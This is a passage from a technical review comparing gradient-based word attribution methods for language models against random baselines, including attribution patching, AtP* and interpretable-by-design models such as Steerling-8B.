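Another of their experiments suggests that shifts in attention are part of the explanation. Removing a word can redirect attention among the remaining words, and a gradient taken at the original text may not predict such a large shift. When they altered the text but kept the attention weights from the original run, both methods beat random scores on average in both tests on both smaller models.

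Both methods did better on more traditional tests, which use only the ranking of the words. On the three classification tasks, Huang and Chan added words back in order of their scores and measured how often the prediction still differed from the original. For the smaller Llama model, the average was 0.15 for saliency and 0.14 for gradient times input, compared with 0.21 for random order.

Huang and Chan also test their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. It had the best average in the "remove" test on all three models. But they chose its number of layers separately for each dataset and model, based on its results on the same measures, an advantage the other methods did not have. On the largest model, its lead over raw attention weights was only 0.420 to 0.416.

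### When random words do better

A comparison with random words is also central to Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*. They keep the highest-scoring 20% of tokens, alter the rest and measure how much of the prediction survives:

share retained = (altered score − empty-text score) / (original score − empty-text score)

They then do the same with 50 random sets of tokens of equal size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the method beats, so a useless method should score about 50%. They test seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They call one of their two attribution methods "gradient" but don't specify whether it is saliency or gradient times input, so it is unclear which of these the results apply to.

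The table gives the gradient's win rates for four of the models when the test deletes the other tokens.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.0% | 42.6% | 29.5% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.4% | 68.6% | 83.7% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 47.4% | 97.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.4% | 91.4% | 53.9% | 55.1% |

The gradient's win rate was below 50% in 14 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four datasets. The poor results on SST-2 fit those of Huang and Chan, who found no advantage over random scores when the test kept so little text. But gradient scores can also be very good at identifying the words a model depends on, as with Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, where the win rate was 97.2%.

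In some of the worst cases, gradient scores were high for the opening "a" of a film-review sentence and low for adjectives such as "gorgeous". This may be because many transformers attend heavily to the first tokens of a text, whatever they are. For this reason, Tan and colleagues exclude special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning, when they rescale their scores.

The result can also depend on how the test alters the text. Besides deleting the unwanted tokens, Basu and Chakraborty replaced them with tokens from other examples, which keeps the text at its original length. In their example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", they keep only "gorgeous" and "seductive". For the same explanation, the win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with replacement.

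The largest difference in their English results was for attention scores on e-SNLI with Llama 3.2, where the result fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. The gradient's result barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. But in a test of 100 SST-2 sentences with GPT-2, the gradient's win rate was 52.8% with deletion and 22.0% when "unknown" tokens replaced the other words.

On short texts, attention scores tended to have higher win rates with deletion than with replacement, but on the long IMDb reviews, their win rates were higher with replacement for most models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it badly, while replacement at least preserves its length.

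Results also varied widely between languages. For GPT-2, the gradient's win rate was about 15% on French reviews and 66% on Hindi ones. The French figure is uncertain, because another table in the same work gives 49.6%, also with 20% of the tokens. The datasets also differ between languages. When Basu and Chakraborty translated English sentences into French and German, the win rates differed considerably from those on original texts in those languages.

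On e-SNLI, rewording the prompt raised the gradient's win rate for GPT-2 from 14.7% to 68.6%. GPT-2 was right only about a third of the time with either prompt, no better than guessing among three labels, so any method had little successful reasoning to explain. Basu and Chakraborty recommend altering the text in at least two ways and treating disagreement between the results as uncertainty. They also found no correlation between win rates and agreement with human annotators in the three models they checked.

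### Gradient times a change in activation

The same calculation can estimate the effect of a component inside the model, such as an attention head. Activation patching measures this effect directly, using two prompts, for example one about "companies" and one about "a company". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the second, then measures how the output changes. Each component needs a separate run.

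Attribution patching estimates all these changes from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

estimated change in output = (new activation − old activation) · ∂f/∂activation

Apart from the sign, gradient times input is the special case in which the activation is a token's embedding and the new value is zero. The output is often contrastive, such as the logit of "are" minus that of "is". Tan and colleagues compare two output tokens rather than two prompts, partly because suitable pairs of prompts are hard to construct for real failures.

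Kramár and colleagues (2024), who propose an improved version called AtP*, identify two ways the estimate can miss an important component. The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first token's softmax input is 10 higher than the second's. The first token's attention weight is then 0.99995, and the weight's rate of change with respect to the score difference is only 0.000045. If the second prompt reverses the lead, the score difference changes by −20. The gradient gives an estimated fall of about 0.0009 in the weight, but the weight actually falls from almost 1 to almost 0.

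AtP* fixes this by recalculating the softmax with the new values, then multiplying the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. This computes the softmax, the most nonlinear step, exactly without rerunning the whole model for each component.

The second problem is that opposing effects can cancel in the gradient. Suppose a component directly raises the output by 3 per unit but also causes a later layer to lower it by 3 per unit. The total gradient is 0, but if the later layer can lower the output by at most 1, a one-unit change raises the output by 2. AtP* runs several backward passes, blocks the gradient through a different layer in each, and averages the absolute values of the results. The pass that blocks the cancelling layer gives 3, so the component no longer appears irrelevant. The average is useful for finding such components, but it doesn't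 estimate the signed effect.

GIM, a later method by Edin and colleagues, corrects a related softmax problem but isn't suited to testing one attention score at a time.

### Where guided backpropagation stands

These evaluations provide no direct evidence about guided backpropagation. Neither Huang and Chan nor Walker and Ewetz include it in their comparisons, and Tan and colleagues use AttnLRP for their main analysis. For models without ReLU modules, such as the Llama family, standard guided backpropagation software would return the plain gradient anyway.

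Walker and Ewetz cite guided backpropagation as a precedent for setting negative scores to zero in CAGE. They tested CAGE without this step on 100 questions with Qwen 3 8B. The table shows deletion test results with scores from removing sentences, where lower is better.

| Version of CAGE | Deletion result |
|---|---|
| Negative scores set to zero, rows rescaled | 0.186 |
| Negative scores set to zero, no rescaling | 0.212 |
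| Negative scores kept, no rescaling | 0.214 |

Nearly all the benefit came from rescaling, and dropping the negative scores made almost no difference by itself. This is weak evidence about guided backpropagation, because CAGE drops negative scores between tokens, while guided backpropagation drops negative signals at hidden units. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that removing negative signals makes scores more faithful.

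### Can a gradient predict an intervention?

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that gradient scores are not guaranteed to be faithful in ordinary language models. A gradient predicts the effect of removing a word only if the model is roughly linear over the whole change, and ordinary training does nothing to encourage that. Users may also not know how linear a particular model is.

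Steerling-8B's developers require a faithful score to predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance, and the intervention to resemble something in the model's training data. They propose building models that meet these conditions from the start. Steerling-8B is trained to fill in masked tokens, so its training inputs already include masked words. A word's score is the drop in the logit when a mask replaces that word.

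They have an interest in the argument because it supports the kind of model they build, but the mathematics is sound, and the film classifier is an example of the problem. Their alternative defines a word's score as the effect of masking it. This score is exact for that word but may not predict the effect of masking two words together, for example when either of two words of praise is enough for a positive verdict.

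The results for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI and for the 70-billion-parameter model on writing tasks show that gradients can carry information about what happens when words are removed, even though nothing guarantees it. In other cases in the same two studies, random words did better, and a user cannot tell from the scores alone which case applies.

A user who can run the model can check gradient scores by removing words and comparing the change in output with the predicted change. Checking every word is slow. On the smaller Llama model, Huang and Chan needed 0.63 seconds per film review for saliency and 45.2 seconds for a method that zeroes each token's representation in turn. Checking only the few highest-scoring words takes much less time, but it would miss any important word with a gradient score near zero.
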